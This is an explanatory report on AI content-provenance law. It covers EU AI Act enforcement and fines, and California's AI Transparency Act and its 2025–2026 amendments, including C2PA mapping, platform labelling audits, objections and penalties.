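Under the amended Act, the AI Office enforces the rules for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. It also enforces them for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other cases. For example, a major AI company's own chatbot would normally fall under the AI Office, while a start-up's image app built on another company's model would normally fall under a national authority. The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

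A company that violates Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. Authorities may reduce a fine if the company has implemented the code's commitments.

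## California: the AI Transparency Act and its amendments

California can penalise companies that fail to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, and from 2027 it will require large platforms to show their users the marks. The California AI Transparency Act describes the kind of standard that companies should use without naming C2PA, though C2PA fits the description fairly well. A C2PA manifest can hold all the information that the act currently requires, but a manifest alone does not satisfy the act because it is too easy to remove.

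### Four statutes

| Statute | Signed | What it did | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | September 2024 | Created the duties of AI providers | 1 January 2026, later postponed |
| AB 853 | 13 October 2025 | Postponed the start and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and capture devices | 2 August 2026 for providers, 1 January 2027 for platforms and hosting sites, 1 January 2028 for capture devices |
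| SB 1000 | 30 September 2026 | Rewrote the provider duties and the main definitions | Immediately |
| AB 2713 | 30 September 2026 | Rewrote the platform duties | 1 January 2027 |

The *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the California Business and Professions Code, originally applied to "covered providers", the makers of generative AI systems that were publicly accessible in California and had over a million monthly users. They had to offer a free tool for detecting their own system's output and give users the option of a visible label, termed a "manifest disclosure" in the statute but unrelated to a C2PA manifest. They also had to include a "latent disclosure", origin information that a viewer can't see. If a provider licensed its system to another company, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the marking capability, and the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours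 of discovering that the licensee had removed it.

SB 1000 (text available from the news organisation CalMatters, 2026) replaced much of this after two months. It removed the user threshold, partly to cover people who download and modify open-source systems, according to the bill analysis *California AI Transparency Act* (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, 2026). It also dropped the visible-label option. The detection tool became a "disclosure verification tool", which can belong to a third party. The latent disclosure now also covers content that the system altered, except for minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colour.

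SB 1000 also changed the licensing rules. A provider that knows a licensee has made the system non-compliant has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment services to cover only video games without user-generated content.

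The platform duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), they must detect provenance data, show whether it identifies content as AI-generated or captured by a device, and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip the data. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which appears to refer to this rule. The rule does not cover ordinary users, who can still take screenshots.

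AB 853 let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering a download of the content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners feared this would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 2713 (2026). Under AB 2713, platforms can now offer the provenance data alone, in a format that makes it hard to attach to other content.

Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures in its output. For devices first produced for sale from 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that the manufacturer, device and time are embedded by default in the content they capture.

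The act also influenced the EU's code of practice. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three chairs of the code's working group on marking say that the act "played an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate their rules. Their account is first-hand, but they do not identify any particular rule, and it appears in a press release by the act's author. The act cannot have influenced Article 50 itself, which the EU finished before California passed SB 942.

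### Did the 2024 wording leave a gap?

Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, told legislators that the 2024 law did not require providers' marks to be consistent or interoperable with widely adopted standards. The texts only partly support his claim.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's latent disclosure | "consistent with widely accepted industry standards" (SB 942) | "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" (SB 1000) |
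| Definition of provenance data | Data in the content or its metadata for verifying authenticity, origin or history, with no reference to standards (SB 942) | Information on origin and history whose format meets, or can work alongside, "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body" (SB 1000) |
| What platforms must detect | Data compliant with such specifications (AB 853) | Any provenance data, but with no duty to act on data that is neither compliant nor interoperable with such specifications (AB 2713) |

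SB 942 contained a standards requirement, but AB 853 created a narrow gap by using a stricter test for platforms. A provider could have used a format that the industry accepted but no standards body had adopted, and platforms could have ignored it.

SB 1000 reduces this risk but doesn't quite remove it. Its new definition of provenance data has the stricter wording, but the clause on latent disclosures still refers only to "industry standards" and doesn't use the defined term. A provider that wants platforms to read its marks should choose a format that satisfies both the definition and the clause.

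### Does C2PA qualify, and who decides?

The phrase "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body" means that companies must use the specification widely and a suitable body must have adopted it. C2PA does well on the first requirement. IPTC notes that OpenAI and Google both use C2PA manifests to identify their images as AI-generated. Several of the largest platforms also sit on C2PA's steering committee.

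The second test is less certain because the act does not define an "established standards-setting body". C2PA has a formal membership and a legal home in the Linux Foundation's standards arm, so it probably qualifies. Someone could object that it is a young industry coalition approving its own work. Publication by ISO, which is still pending, would largely answer that objection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of AB 853, describes C2PA as a group developing technical standards for provenance. It also quotes Consumer Reports, which supported the bill partly because it would speed up adoption of standards such as C2PA's. Truepic, one of C2PA's founders, also supported the bill. This suggests that legislators knew which standard companies were likely to use but chose not to name it in the legislation.

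The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed AB 853, pointed to its own standard, ANSI/CTA-2125, as an alternative to C2PA. IPTC's photo metadata is perhaps a stronger candidate, since IPTC is a long-established standards body and Meta AI uses the IPTC source-type field without a C2PA manifest. Platforms may therefore have to read both C2PA and IPTC metadata. But ordinary IPTC metadata is unsigned and easy to edit, so it would be hard to reconcile with the act's requirement that disclosures resist tampering.

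No agency keeps a list of approved standards. An early draft of SB 942, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), would have required the state's Department of Technology to review the disclosure rules every two years, but the final law omits this requirement. Companies therefore have to rely on their own reading of the law until a case arises. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel decide whom to sue, and the courts make the final judgement.

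### From the required information to C2PA fields

SB 1000 lists what a latent disclosure must convey. C2PA has a place for every item that currently applies.

| Required item | Place in a C2PA manifest | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | The organisation named in the signing certificate | The signer may be another company, such as a hosting service |
| System's name and version | The software details in the claim or in the "created" action | C2PA makes the version optional |
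| Time and date of creation or alteration | The time recorded with the action | The outside time-stamp shows when the software signed the claim, which may be later |
| Unique identifier | The manifest's own identifier | It disappears with the manifest unless a watermark also carries it |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | The "created" or "edited" action, with the digitalSourceType value | Some platforms don't read the value |

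From 2029, the disclosure must also indicate whether the system is mainly assistive technology. A provider could add this as a custom assertion, but other companies' software might not be able to interpret it.

Content Credentials have difficulty meeting the requirement that the disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A signature deals reasonably well with tampering because a validator can detect it, but it does not prevent removal. When The Decoder, a technology news site, tested a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, the official download button kept the Content Credentials, but they were easy to remove because right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

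The act offers a way around this by letting the disclosure link to its information on a permanent website. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis explains that a short link can appear many times within one item, so it can survive cropping. C2PA's "durable" design, in which a watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest, could work similarly and may be the easiest way to meet both the information and durability requirements.

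A provider that uses only a manifest could argue that nothing more durable is "technically feasible". SB 1000 applies that qualification to the whole duty, while SB 942 applied it only to the information and durability requirements. The argument looks weak because the EU code also calls for a watermark from its signatories. But no known watermark survives every attack, so the courts may have to decide how much durability is feasible.

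Downloadable models are harder, because a company can't safely include its signing key with them, and people who modify a model may be able to remove a built-in watermark.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight major social platforms. According to the newspaper's text in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this. The test used a single clip, so it can't establish a failure rate, but the same result on all eight platforms suggests that removing credentials was normal.

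In a larger audit of labelling in October 2025, the publication Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%.

In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator tested the same five platforms with output from three generators. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images). TikTok missed most of the test content despite its 3 billion AI labels, so a high label count doesn't mean that a platform labels most AI content.

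IPTC's account of the second audit suggests that a shared format isn't enough to ensure that platforms recognise AI images. Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, apparently because those platforms did not check the field Meta uses.

None of this broke California's platform rules, which had not yet taken effect. From January 2027, a platform that knows its upload process removes manifests will struggle to deny that it strips them "knowingly". The old manifest won't match a compressed file, but the platform could sign a new manifest that links to the old one.

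On 12 August 2026, ten days after the provider duties began, Indicator reported that it had found detectors from six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The other seven companies may not have broken the law, since the duty to offer one applied only to covered providers.

### Objections and replies

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which sponsored AB 853, objected to losing the visible label because it is the easiest way for people to see where content came from. Becker replied that visible labels can make people assume that anything without one is authentic. The Senate privacy committee also noted concerns that the labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, also cited reports of offenders labelling real child sexual abuse material as AI-generated so that investigators would give it less attention.

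The practical loss is probably modest, because the label was optional for users and someone who wanted to deceive people would not have chosen it. Platform notices should partly replace it from 2027, although they could create the same false confidence in unlabelled content.

Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may speak through AI-generated voices. A mark could misrepresent their own words as synthetic or reveal their disability. According to the Assembly privacy committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the group proposed exempting audio-based assistive technology, but Becker worried that bad actors would abuse an exemption. Until 2029, the final law exempts systems that are mainly assistive technology. After that, the disclosure must identify them as assistive, which could still reveal a user's disability.

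TechNet, an industry association, wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, because a provider may not know or control what its customers generate. SB 1000 includes no such exemption, but it states that providers need not monitor licensees. A system available only to business customers might fall outside the act if it isn't "publicly accessible".

The verification tool must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it. The required notice must warn that the person can't retract it from copies already in circulation. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information. Providers must not require personal information for access to their AI systems beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this could stop a company from requiring an email address to open an account, which legislators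 probably didn't intend.

### Possible legal challenges

Nobody appears to have challenged the act in court as of December 2026. Courts have blocked two other California laws on election deepfakes, AB 2655, which requires platforms to remove or label certain election content, and AB 2839, which prohibits people from distributing it. The AI Transparency Act requires factual information about how a file was made and bans no content, so it should be easier to defend on free-speech grounds. The duty on platforms to display that information is probably more vulnerable to a challenge than the duty on AI companies to embed it.

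Federal policy is another source of uncertainty. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes growing tension in US AI governance around the September signings. Congress could override state marking rules, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Penalties

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that offers no verification tool for 30 days could owe $150,000. If it also omitted latent disclosures, a court might count that separately and double the total. The act does not specify whether each unmarked image is a separate violation. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and they recover their legal costs if they win.

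Falsely presenting a system as mainly assistive technology carries a penalty of $50,000 per day. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029, and the ordinary $5,000 penalty expressly excludes this offence. As written, the ban on these false claims will then have no penalty of its own.

SB 1000 also stops lawsuits filed before 30 September 2026 over conduct that is lawful under the new text. For example, a city attorney who had sued a company in August for not offering a visible label could not continue the case.

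These penalties are small for a large company. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, far below the EU's maximum fine for a company that size. But small companies face the same daily penalty, and SB 1000 brought many of them under the act by removing the user threshold.
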